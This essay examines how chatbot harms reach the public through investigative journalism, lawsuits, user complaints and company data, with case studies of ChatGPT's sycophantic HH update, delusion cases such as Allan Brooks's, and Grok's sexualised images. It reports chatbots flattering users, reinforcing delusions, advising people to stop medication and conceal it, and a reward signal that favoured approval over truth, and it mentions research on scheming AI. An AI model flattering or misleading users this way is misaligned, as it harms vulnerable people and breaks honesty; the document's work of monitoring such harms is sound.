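# Investigative journalism as the de facto incident detection system for chatbot harms

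## How a chatbot harm becomes publicly known

Chatbots are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, lets users talk to invented characters. Around half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Users, families and reporters have described chatbots that reinforced delusions, encouraged self-harm or flirted with children.

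When a chatbot harms someone, public bodies may not hear of it. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), an early review of the harms, drew largely on news stories because nobody had monitored the harms systematically. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that in aviation, specialist teams investigate failures and public databases keep the results. The nearest equivalent for chatbots has been investigative journalism, aided by lawsuits, users' complaints and occasional company disclosures.

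Chatbot harms are hard to detect partly because the conversations are private. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* that Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She died by suicide in February 2025, leaving hundreds of pages of conversation. The chatbot's part would have stayed unknown if nobody had opened them. Users who survive may be no better able to report a harm. People with a delusion don't usually recognize it as one, and people harmed by bad medical advice may blame the illness.

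Only the company holds all the logs. A developer can collect comprehensive data on its own system's incidents, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, but outsiders cannot analyse the data or hold the developer to account while the data stay inside the company. Getting the data can require a court order. Newspapers suing OpenAI over its training methods needed one from a federal judge to obtain 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A wrongful-death suit over a murder-suicide alleges that OpenAI refused to give the estate the full chat logs, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

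OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also refused to release dead users' conversations to researchers without those users' consent. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, called his privacy argument "a little rich" (Giacomazzo, *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother*, October 2026). His objection is serious, since the dead cannot consent. But the conversations were never private from OpenAI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve the company's models.

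### Four channels

An *incident* is a harm or near miss that credible evidence links to the use of an AI system. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives an example of a near miss in which a bank employee steps in as the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to send the money. Chatbot harms become known through four *channels*: press reporting, lawsuits and inquests, users' public complaints, and company data.

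Reporters often learn of a chatbot harm when a user or relative writes in or an employee leaks something. They see what those people choose to show, which can be a great deal. After Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026, New York Times reporters got access to all of her ChatGPT transcripts, more than 270,000 messages in English and Chinese (Cara, 2026, *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*). Such reporting takes up newsroom staff time and requires the family to make the worst weeks of its life public.

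A lawsuit requires an injured person or a bereaved family, and a lawyer willing to take the case. An inquest, which is an official inquiry into a death, requires a coroner instead. Courts, unlike reporters, can compel a company to hand over internal records, but they are slow and expensive, and most complaints never reach court. Meetali Jain, the lawyer behind the first wrongful-death cases against generative AI companies, estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). Chatbot makers had faced more than two dozen suits by May 2026, with Jain involved in nearly half, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026).

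That makes roughly a dozen suits from 250 approaches, or about one in twenty. This is a rough figure, since one suit can cover several people and some of the 250 may still sue. A suit can also end before the evidence is presented at trial. Character.AI, for example, told the Bureau that it had settled all the claims in families' lawsuits over alleged injuries to minors.

Complaining in public takes little effort. A user posts screenshots, or a relative fills in a form, and the evidence is limited to what that person has seen. But somebody has to notice the harm first. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered through its website. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. The second group's reports were about 38 percentage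 points more likely to describe loss of insight. The paper offers two possible explanations. Relatives may write in about the worst cases, or people who have lost insight may be less able to recognise or report what is happening to them. If the second is right, public complaints work least well for detecting the most severe delusions.

The last channel is *telemetry*, the data a company collects from the use of its own product. Only the company can start this channel, which can cover every conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes automated classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, backed by human reviewers. Nobody else has evidence this complete, but a scan only finds what its designers set it to find. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprinted New York Times investigation, OpenAI's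 investigators once looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

People also have to read what the scans find. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up. A company that publishes its findings risks its reputation and provides evidence to the people suing it.

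Cases also pass between these channels. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on usable logs from only 19 users. Some came through the Human Line Project, journalists referred others, and several had already appeared in prominent news stories. The same person can therefore appear in a newspaper, a support group's files and an academic paper, and readers may mistake one case for three.

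### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route from these channels to a searchable public record as a funnel with six filters. Wan's case shows how each filter works. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT coached her to come off her seizure medication and encouraged her to keep this from her doctor.

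1. **Detection.** The harm occurs and somebody could notice it. A death passes easily. A year of growing dependence on a chatbot may not, even for the user.
2. **Attribution.** Somebody recognises the AI system's part in it. Wan's case could easily have stopped here, because the official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and nothing in those words points to a chatbot.
3. **Recording.** A record comes into being and survives. Wan's transcripts did. A user who deletes the history, or a family without the password, may have nothing to show.
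4. **Disclosure and reporting.** The record reaches someone who reports it. Wan's parents sued and their lawyers published the complaint; another family might have preferred to grieve in private.
5. **Capture.** An *incident database*, a public and structured collection of incident records, picks up the report. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, send in articles they happen to have read.
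6. **Scope.** The report fits the database's definitions. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for a specific event and to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A wrong answer that nobody relied on will usually fail.

Passing all six does not show that the chatbot caused the harm. The transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote to Wan, but she had a dangerous illness that earlier drugs had failed to control, and no court has considered the claim yet.

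Each filter acts only on the incidents that passed the previous one, so the losses compound. If *p*₁ to *p*₆ are the pass rates, the share of incidents that reaches the database is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆. In a hypothetical year, chatbots worsen the delusions of 10,000 users so badly that each loses a job, loses a marriage or is hospitalized. In the same year, chatbots publicly post 100 abusive messages on a social network.

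| Filter | Delusions: pass rate | Left of 10,000 | Public abuse: pass rate | Left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 5,000 | 100% | 100 |
| Attribution | 20% | 1,000 | 100% | 100 |
| Recording | 50% | 500 | 100% | 100 |
| Disclosure | 10% | 50 | 80% | 80 |
| Capture | 60% | 30 | 75% | 60 |
| Scope | 80% | 24 | 80% | 48 |

None of the rates for delusions looks absurd on its own, and the 10% for disclosure is higher than the one in twenty of Jain's contacts that ended in a lawsuit. Yet only 24 cases in 10,000 reach the database, where the harm that is a hundred times rarer appears twice as often. If a famous news story prompted more families to look through a relative's phone, and attribution rose from 20% to 30%, the database would hold 36 delusion cases instead of 24, a 50% increase even though chatbots had harmed no more people.

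### Delay, bias and the missing denominator

*Detection delay* is the time from the harm to the first public account of it. Wan died around 12 February 2026 and the public learned of ChatGPT's alleged role in late October, so the delay was about eight and a half months. OpenAI held evidence much earlier because it received her messages as she typed them, though storing messages doesn't mean that anyone read them. The result so far is the lawsuit, which joins a larger group of cases against OpenAI in San Francisco. OpenAI had discontinued GPT-4o, the model she mostly used, the day before a family friend found her body. The public account therefore came too late to protect that model's users, though it may still be relevant to later models.

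*Selection bias* is a channel's tendency to surface some kinds of harm and not others, so that its cases do not represent all harms. According to Mengesha and colleagues, harm is most likely to be included when it is acute, dramatic, obviously AI-related and suffered by vocal English speakers with resources, and least likely when it is slow, diffuse and suffered by people who are poor or far away. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases that depend on the media also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

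Court records also give a skewed picture. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared the AI Incident Database with American federal court opinions and found that discrimination and unequal performance made up about 15% of the incidents, while the closest category in the opinions made up under 5%. Company data can make more diligent companies look worse, because those that invest more in detection find more violations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) raises this problem about its own incident index.

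Men make up roughly 80% of the 250 people who have contacted Jain, a lawyer. That figure cannot establish the Bureau's claim that chatbot addiction is "especially prevalent among boys and men", though the claim may be true, because it covers only people who chose to contact one lawyer.

A channel has a *coverage gap* when its bias is so strong that it hardly ever reveals some kind of harm, user, country or product. Of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, three came from Asia and one from Africa. Moore and colleagues left out eight logs because they were not in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, all of them described by a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than in a child's own words. It probably also undercounts slow harms such as dependency, since they rarely produce an event that anyone could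 report.

Even a channel without gaps would yield only a count, and a count needs a denominator. *Exposure* is how many people or conversations could have been affected. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count mixes three things together, which amounts to this:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

If the count doubles, twice as many people may be using chatbots, chatbots may have become twice as dangerous, or reporters may have taken an interest, and the count alone isn't enough to determine which. In the paper's estimates for self-harm conversations in the United States, the harm rose from 2024 to 2025 while the rate per conversation fell. A tally of verified published cases does supply a *lower bound* on the true total, but the bound can be far too low to use as an estimate. In the invented year, the lower bound for delusions is 24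 and the true total is 10,000.

### Finding a harm and measuring it

How much this matters depends on the task. One well-documented case can be enough to discover a new kind of harm, provided that the record includes what the chatbot wrote, the link to the injury is credible and the case is reported early. Selection bias matters little for this task and may even help, since reporters look for strange and extreme cases.

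Measuring how common the harm is requires a fixed definition, a known exposure, and a way of finding cases that doesn't depend on who complained. A random sample is more useful for this than even a thousand vivid stories. Morrin and colleagues distinguish detecting a harm from measuring its prevalence, and offer their 185 reports as "preliminary signal detection" rather than as evidence of prevalence.

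Company data, by contrast, are close to ideal for counting harms once somebody has decided what to count, but poor at revealing a harm that nobody at the company had thought to look for. Mengesha and colleagues concede a similar limit in their method, which estimates trends in known harms and will not identify new ones.

The later cases are judged by whether and how soon a channel revealed a new kind of harm, and by whether anyone could tell from it how many people the harm had affected.

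## Harms users could see for themselves: ChatGPT's flattering update and Grok's sexualised images

Public complaints work fastest when people can see the fault for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that they made fun of it, and the company withdrew it within days. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X could watch its built-in chatbot, Grok, turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised ones on request. Hardly anyone had to investigate to discover either fault. But the complaints about ChatGPT, though quick, missed the more dangerous part of the problem.

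### The update called HH

In spring 2025 OpenAI was revising GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to the New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing how the groups responded. A version that staff called HH won because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

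The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand, and a member of the team said it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users excessively. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem as *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or safety. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion happened outside the formal review. Either way, OpenAI's own staff had raised concerns before the general release.

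The company released HH anyway, because the users who had tried it liked it. It rolled out the update between Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April, and complaints started right away. One user, as a joke, asked ChatGPT what it thought of a plan to open a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

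Users therefore detected the fault within hours, and the whole episode lasted less than a week. Reporters took up the story after users had noticed the problem. On 30 April, Willison (2025) mentioned in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on a software blog, that several journalists had already contacted him about covering it. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch.

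### Why the usage figures looked good

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

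OpenAI then used A/B tests to evaluate the result by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. Users' approval had also helped to train the model, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on such tests whatever else it has learned. OpenAI could have caught the fault with a measurement that got worse as flattery increased, but its release process didn't include one, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

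Averages make this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering model badly worsens the delusions of one user in a thousand. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about ten such people. If they started talking to the chatbot for hours every day, they would raise the return rate, and the company would count them as successes for the update.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call", which seems right, because staff had looked at what the figures could not measure and noticed a problem. But the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The testers' objection was vague, some of them were more worried about tone and style, and a company that dropped every update that made a colleague uneasy would release very little.

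### The flattery that nobody mocked

OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement after the withdrawal, described this version as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users went back to a model that Altman considered too flattering, but there was no second public backlash.

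This was probably because HH was a sudden change, which users could compare with the ChatGPT they had known the day before. GG had been around for a month and must have seemed quite restrained next to HH.

There had been an earlier sign of trouble in March, about a month before the HH affair, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails. The writers said that no person had ever understood them as well as ChatGPT did, and that it was explaining the secrets of the universe to them. Altman passed the emails to a few senior colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that this "got it on our radar". The emails did not show how many people were in the same state, and the company's scans were not yet set up to find out.

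These messages were hard to interpret because the people writing them weren't complaining. The alarm about HH came from users who recognised the flattery, found it annoying and posted screenshots of it. The most seriously affected users believed it, so they had no reason to object and were sending the company something close to thanks. The public learned what the flattery had done to some of these users only through reporters' work on individual cases.

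Complaints can also push a company in the wrong direction. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users protested that it was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them, saying the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The same month the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If OpenAI had measured harm only by complaints, it would have been right to withdraw HH but would also have concluded that GPT-5 was a mistake.

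### Grok's images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned X at the time. Grok has a public account on X. A user could reply to someone else's photograph with a request to alter it, and the account would post the altered picture in the same thread, where anyone could see it.

Requests for Grok to undress people grew through December 2025, then rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from that day, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

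Each image was public as soon as the account posted it, so the detection delay was close to zero. X held the evidence at the same moment because it hosted the posts. It was slower to respond. Its first official statement came on 3 January after nearly a week of backlash, offered no apology for what Grok could do, and blamed the users who had typed the requests, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

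### Counting from outside

Because both the sexualised images and the harmless ones were public, outsiders could work out what share were sexualised, a kind of rate they can almost never calculate for a chatbot.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published the first large count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 of the account's images without filtering them by content, then used a Google model to classify whether each showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether the person was in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave matching proportions. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a single day's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

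The New York Times reporters got their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models over a large batch of the images, one to find those containing women and the other to identify which of those were sexual, and then had a selection checked by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample and classified it with an AI tool, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

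| Who counted | Period covered | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's output | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 of 4.4 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualised women |
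| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 of 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, sexualised adults or children |

These figures are more consistent than they look. The New York Times counted only images of women and made a deliberately conservative estimate, whereas the Center also counted images of men and children. The newspaper's total also works out at roughly 8,000 images an hour, not far from Oh's figure.

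None of these figures is a count of victims. The Center's definition covered anyone in swimwear, and because the Center didn't look at the requests, it couldn't tell a real woman whose photograph a stranger had altered from a person Grok had invented. One victim may also appear in many images.

The most widely repeated figure, roughly 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate. The Center found 101 such images in its sample, and each sampled image represents about 230 on X. With only 101 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, even if every image was classified correctly. By December, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, was writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That wording presents the estimate as a minimum, although the sample establishes a minimum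 of only 101, and it replaces a researcher's category with a legal one.

Outsiders could do this work only because they obtained the posts, and X had not made that easy. Marsh recounts in *Sexualized images on X* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked X in June 2025 for data to study "nudify" tools, under a European law that entitles researchers to public data. X refused. At the end of that year, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers such access. Musk had also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending when the Center counted Grok's images.

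### What regulators and xAI did

Regulators started quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day. The European Union opened an investigation on 26 January, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Canada could do much less because it had no regulator with power over such products, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*.

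Official decisions have taken far longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with no finding yet on whether X broke its duties over illegal content. The European outcome was still pending on 3 December. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Virginia alleges that they removed standard safeguards to win users, according to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). SpaceX's AI subsidiary replies that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. That is hard to reconcile with AI Forensics' finding that plain requests were enough to produce the images. A European ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply in early December.

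Around 8 January, X restricted image generation on the site to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics sampled the account again on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10%. Outsiders could check the fix as well as the harm because the posts were public.

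Users couldn't see what others made in Grok's separate app and website, where images are created in private and the restrictions did not apply. AI Forensics obtained about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content was sexual and far more explicit than anything the account had posted on X. Nobody outside the company knows how many other conversations there were, so this sample can't be used to calculate how often Grok produces such content. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

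European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle read X's three risk assessments and found that none covered Grok and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

### Forums and social media as evidence

In both cases the earliest public warning came from social media, at almost no cost, but it is hard to know what a large number of posts represents.

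Whether a harm gets noticed depends a lot on who posts about it. HH annoyed OpenAI's most vocal users, who knew what ChatGPT normally sounded like and had an audience for their jokes. But many of the people harmed by Grok had never asked it for anything. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to other posts, nearly always somebody else's. A woman who used X could find a sexualised picture of herself in the replies to her posts, and on 5 January one woman publicly demanded that an image of herself be deleted. She might never have known about the image if a stranger had made it in the private app.

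Duplicates distort the count in both directions. Bouchaud describes teenagers, mostly girls, who posted photographs of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Men then added sexual or degrading requests underneath, several of them on the same post. Whether that is one incident or several depends on whether one counts victims or images. A thousand people sharing the same screenshot of the soggy cereal café have still found only one bad answer. A surge in complaints may also mean only that the subject has become popular.

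Errors spread the same way. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gave Oh's figure as 6,700 images in 24 hours, but Bloomberg had reported 6,700 every hour. The hourly figure fits the later counts.

Users' posts can also be faked or incomplete. A contributor to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quoted the chatbot as telling a user, "You are divine and chosen". The quotation may well be genuine, but without the rest of the conversation, readers can't tell whether the user had asked for a role-play, and anyone can edit a screenshot.

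Researchers can reduce some of these problems by collecting posts systematically. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, gathered more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared on X. They were looking for AI systems that covertly pursue goals of their own, but the method would suit other harms. It has four stages:

1. **Collection.** A program searches for combinations of terms, such as the name of a chatbot together with words for the behaviour. It keeps only posts that contain an image or a link to a shared conversation.
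2. **Pre-screening.** Posts that are clearly irrelevant drop out.
3. **Scoring.** Each remaining report gets a mark out of nine for how clearly it shows the behaviour, and needs at least five to count.
4. **Incident analysis.** The researchers merge reports of the same event, so that a popular screenshot counts once.

Shared links are stronger evidence than screenshots because the chatbot's own website displays the conversation and the user cannot doctor it. But screenshots cover programs that have no share button, and they often come with an explanation of what went wrong. The researchers also tracked how many posts only discussed the subject, which helps distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in interest. Posts can be collected this way within minutes of appearing, and they include events too small or too technical for a newspaper to cover.

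It still depends on somebody choosing to post, and on search terms that match how that person describes the event. A search for complaints about ChatGPT's flattery will probably find posts that mock it, but will miss a post from a user who believes that ChatGPT has revealed the secrets of the universe and shares the conversation as a discovery.

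## How reporters uncovered chatbot delusions in 2025

People who believed that ChatGPT had revealed a great truth to them didn't complain about it, but many wanted to share the discovery. In March 2025, Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at The New York Times, was getting puzzling emails similar to those OpenAI's leaders were receiving. She explained in The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025) that she had been getting strange emails for decades, but never before from people whom a chatbot had told to write to her. The same month, a mother in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication.

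OpenAI, Hill and the FTC therefore all had evidence of the problem at about the same time. OpenAI looked into its emails privately, and the complaint stayed in the FTC's files until a news site asked for it. Hill wrote back to the people who had emailed her and began interviewing them.

### From a forum thread to nearly 50 cases

Many of the first public accounts came from relatives. DailyAI's *ChatGPT Is Making People Think They're Gods and Their Families Are Terrified* (2025) reported on 9 May that people in a Reddit thread called "ChatGPT induced psychosis" had described family members who thought ChatGPT was divine or had given them a cosmic mission. A magazine story quoted in Belshaw's *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"* described the founder of a clairvoyance forum who had opened a thread for "synthetic intelligences awakening into presence". Psychosis is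 a loss of contact with reality, and "AI psychosis" became the popular name for these episodes, though researchers tend to write of AI-associated delusions.

In June the technology site Futurism published two stories based largely on interviews with families. The first was *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025). The second, *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025), had come out by 28 June and also reported broken marriages, lost jobs and homelessness.

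Hill's first story on the delusions appeared in the Times on 13 June. It opened with Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had come to believe he was living in a simulation. ChatGPT told him to change the drugs he was taking and to have "minimal interaction" with people, according to a passage quoted by the blogger John Gruber (2025). The story also covered Alexander Taylor, a Florida man with a diagnosed mental illness. He had started writing a novel with ChatGPT around March, fallen in love with a character called Juliet, and become distraught when she disappeared. Police reportedly killed him in April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Eugene Torres* page.

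The Wall Street Journal followed in July with a profile of Jacob Irwin, a young autistic man who was hospitalized with psychosis after ChatGPT led him to believe he had made a scientific breakthrough. In August the Journal published a search of thousands of shared chats, the Times published a study of one man's entire conversation, and the news site Gizmodo published complaints from the FTC's files. Two reporters at Bloomberg Businessweek spent two months interviewing nearly twenty people who had experienced delusions or watched a relative go through them, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Chatbot Delusions*. Many had never spoken publicly.

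By November the Times had moved on to what OpenAI had known. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. According to the text in Khaleej Times, they found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The article doesn't define a crisis or explain how the reporters checked each case, and the word "during" leaves open whether the chatbot caused the crisis.

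### Reading one conversation in full

The most thorough of these investigations was about Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. The Times published it on 8 August, and the Indian paper DT Next reprinted it as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

On 6 May Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi, because his son had shown him a video about it. The conversation moved on to physics, and ChatGPT called a vague remark of his "incredibly insightful". Within hours it was calling his ideas revolutionary. Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy".

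Over the next three weeks, ChatGPT claimed to have used his mathematics to break the encryption that protects global payments, and told him to warn the authorities. He wrote to the National Security Agency and phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. When hardly anyone answered, ChatGPT told him it was because his findings were so serious. He was skipping meals and losing sleep. Finally he described all this to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". After some argument, ChatGPT then said that none of it was real.

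Brooks reported this to OpenAI's customer support. The first replies were formulaic and seemed to come from an AI system, but eventually somebody wrote that the case "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". Brooks also posted a comment on Reddit, which is how the Times found him.

The reporters then asked for Brooks's complete chat history. It ran to more than 3,000 pages, with about 90,000 words from him and over a million from ChatGPT. The reporters read hundreds of pages themselves, used AI systems to find passages by theme and summarise each day, and wrote code to check the statistics. The AI summaries may have missed things, but the story's main statistics didn't depend on them.

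The reporters then took the material to experts. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, looked at the formulas and the code, and said that a chatbot asked to verify something will often "just cheat". Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, identified the point where ChatGPT's tone had turned from accurate to flattering. Toner had been on the OpenAI board that tried to remove Altman. The reporters also spoke to Brooks's best friend, who had believed in the discovery too and had hoped to get rich from it.

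The clinicians disagreed about whether Brooks had been psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, read hundreds of pages and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She thought his cannabis use was significant, since cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked it for decades without trouble, and the therapist he began seeing in July did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. So even in the best-documented case of the year, it isn't clear whether he was ill or, if he was, what illness he had.

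Finally, the Times sent parts of the transcript to OpenAI for comment. The reporters could also use the full log to test the company's claims. Altman had recently said that when conversations go down this sort of rabbit hole, "we try to cut them off". Vasan saw no sign of that in the pages she read.

A few screenshots would have left open the possibility that Brooks had coaxed ChatGPT into playing along, but the full log shows him asking it for a reality check more than 50 times. Other people can also re-examine a full log, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later did with this one, according to Fortune (2025).

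OpenAI received every message as Brooks typed it, and had his own report soon after his delusion ended in late May. Brooks gave the first public account in a Reddit comment, and the newspaper story came about ten weeks after the delusion ended. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), carries the date of the newspaper story, so anyone who used it as the date of the harm would find no delay. Hill (2025) wrote on Bluesky that Brooks and six other plaintiffs sued OpenAI on 6 November, blaming ChatGPT for mental breakdowns and four suicides.

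### Shared chats and federal complaints

Brooks had come forward, so his case revealed little about people who hadn't. The Journal's reporters found a way to look for them. ChatGPT lets users create a public link to a conversation, and Sam Schechner, a reporter in Paris, heard that search engines had indexed many of these links. Sam Kessler, a data reporter, helped collect them, according to the paper's Online Journalism Awards entry, *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*.

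Wall Street Journal reporters gathered 96,000 transcripts that users had shared between May 2023 and August 2025, and read more than 100 that were unusually long. Dozens showed delusional characteristics, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*. ChatGPT told one user that they were a "Starseed" from the planet Lyra, and another that the Antichrist would cause a financial apocalypse within two months.

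None of these people needed to contact a journalist, so the search is good evidence that the pattern existed beyond reporters' inboxes. It is much weaker evidence of how common the pattern was. Every user had chosen to create a link, so the chats were not the "random assortment" that Landymore called them in *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis*. Someone who thinks they have made a great discovery has more reason to create a link than someone asking about a rash. Dividing "dozens" by 96,000 gives a rate of 0.1% at most, but this may be too low because the reporters left nearly all of the chats unread.

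The transcripts also don't show whether the user believed what ChatGPT wrote, was playing a game, or later lost a job over it. Without a link to actual harm or a near miss, most of these chats wouldn't count as incidents.

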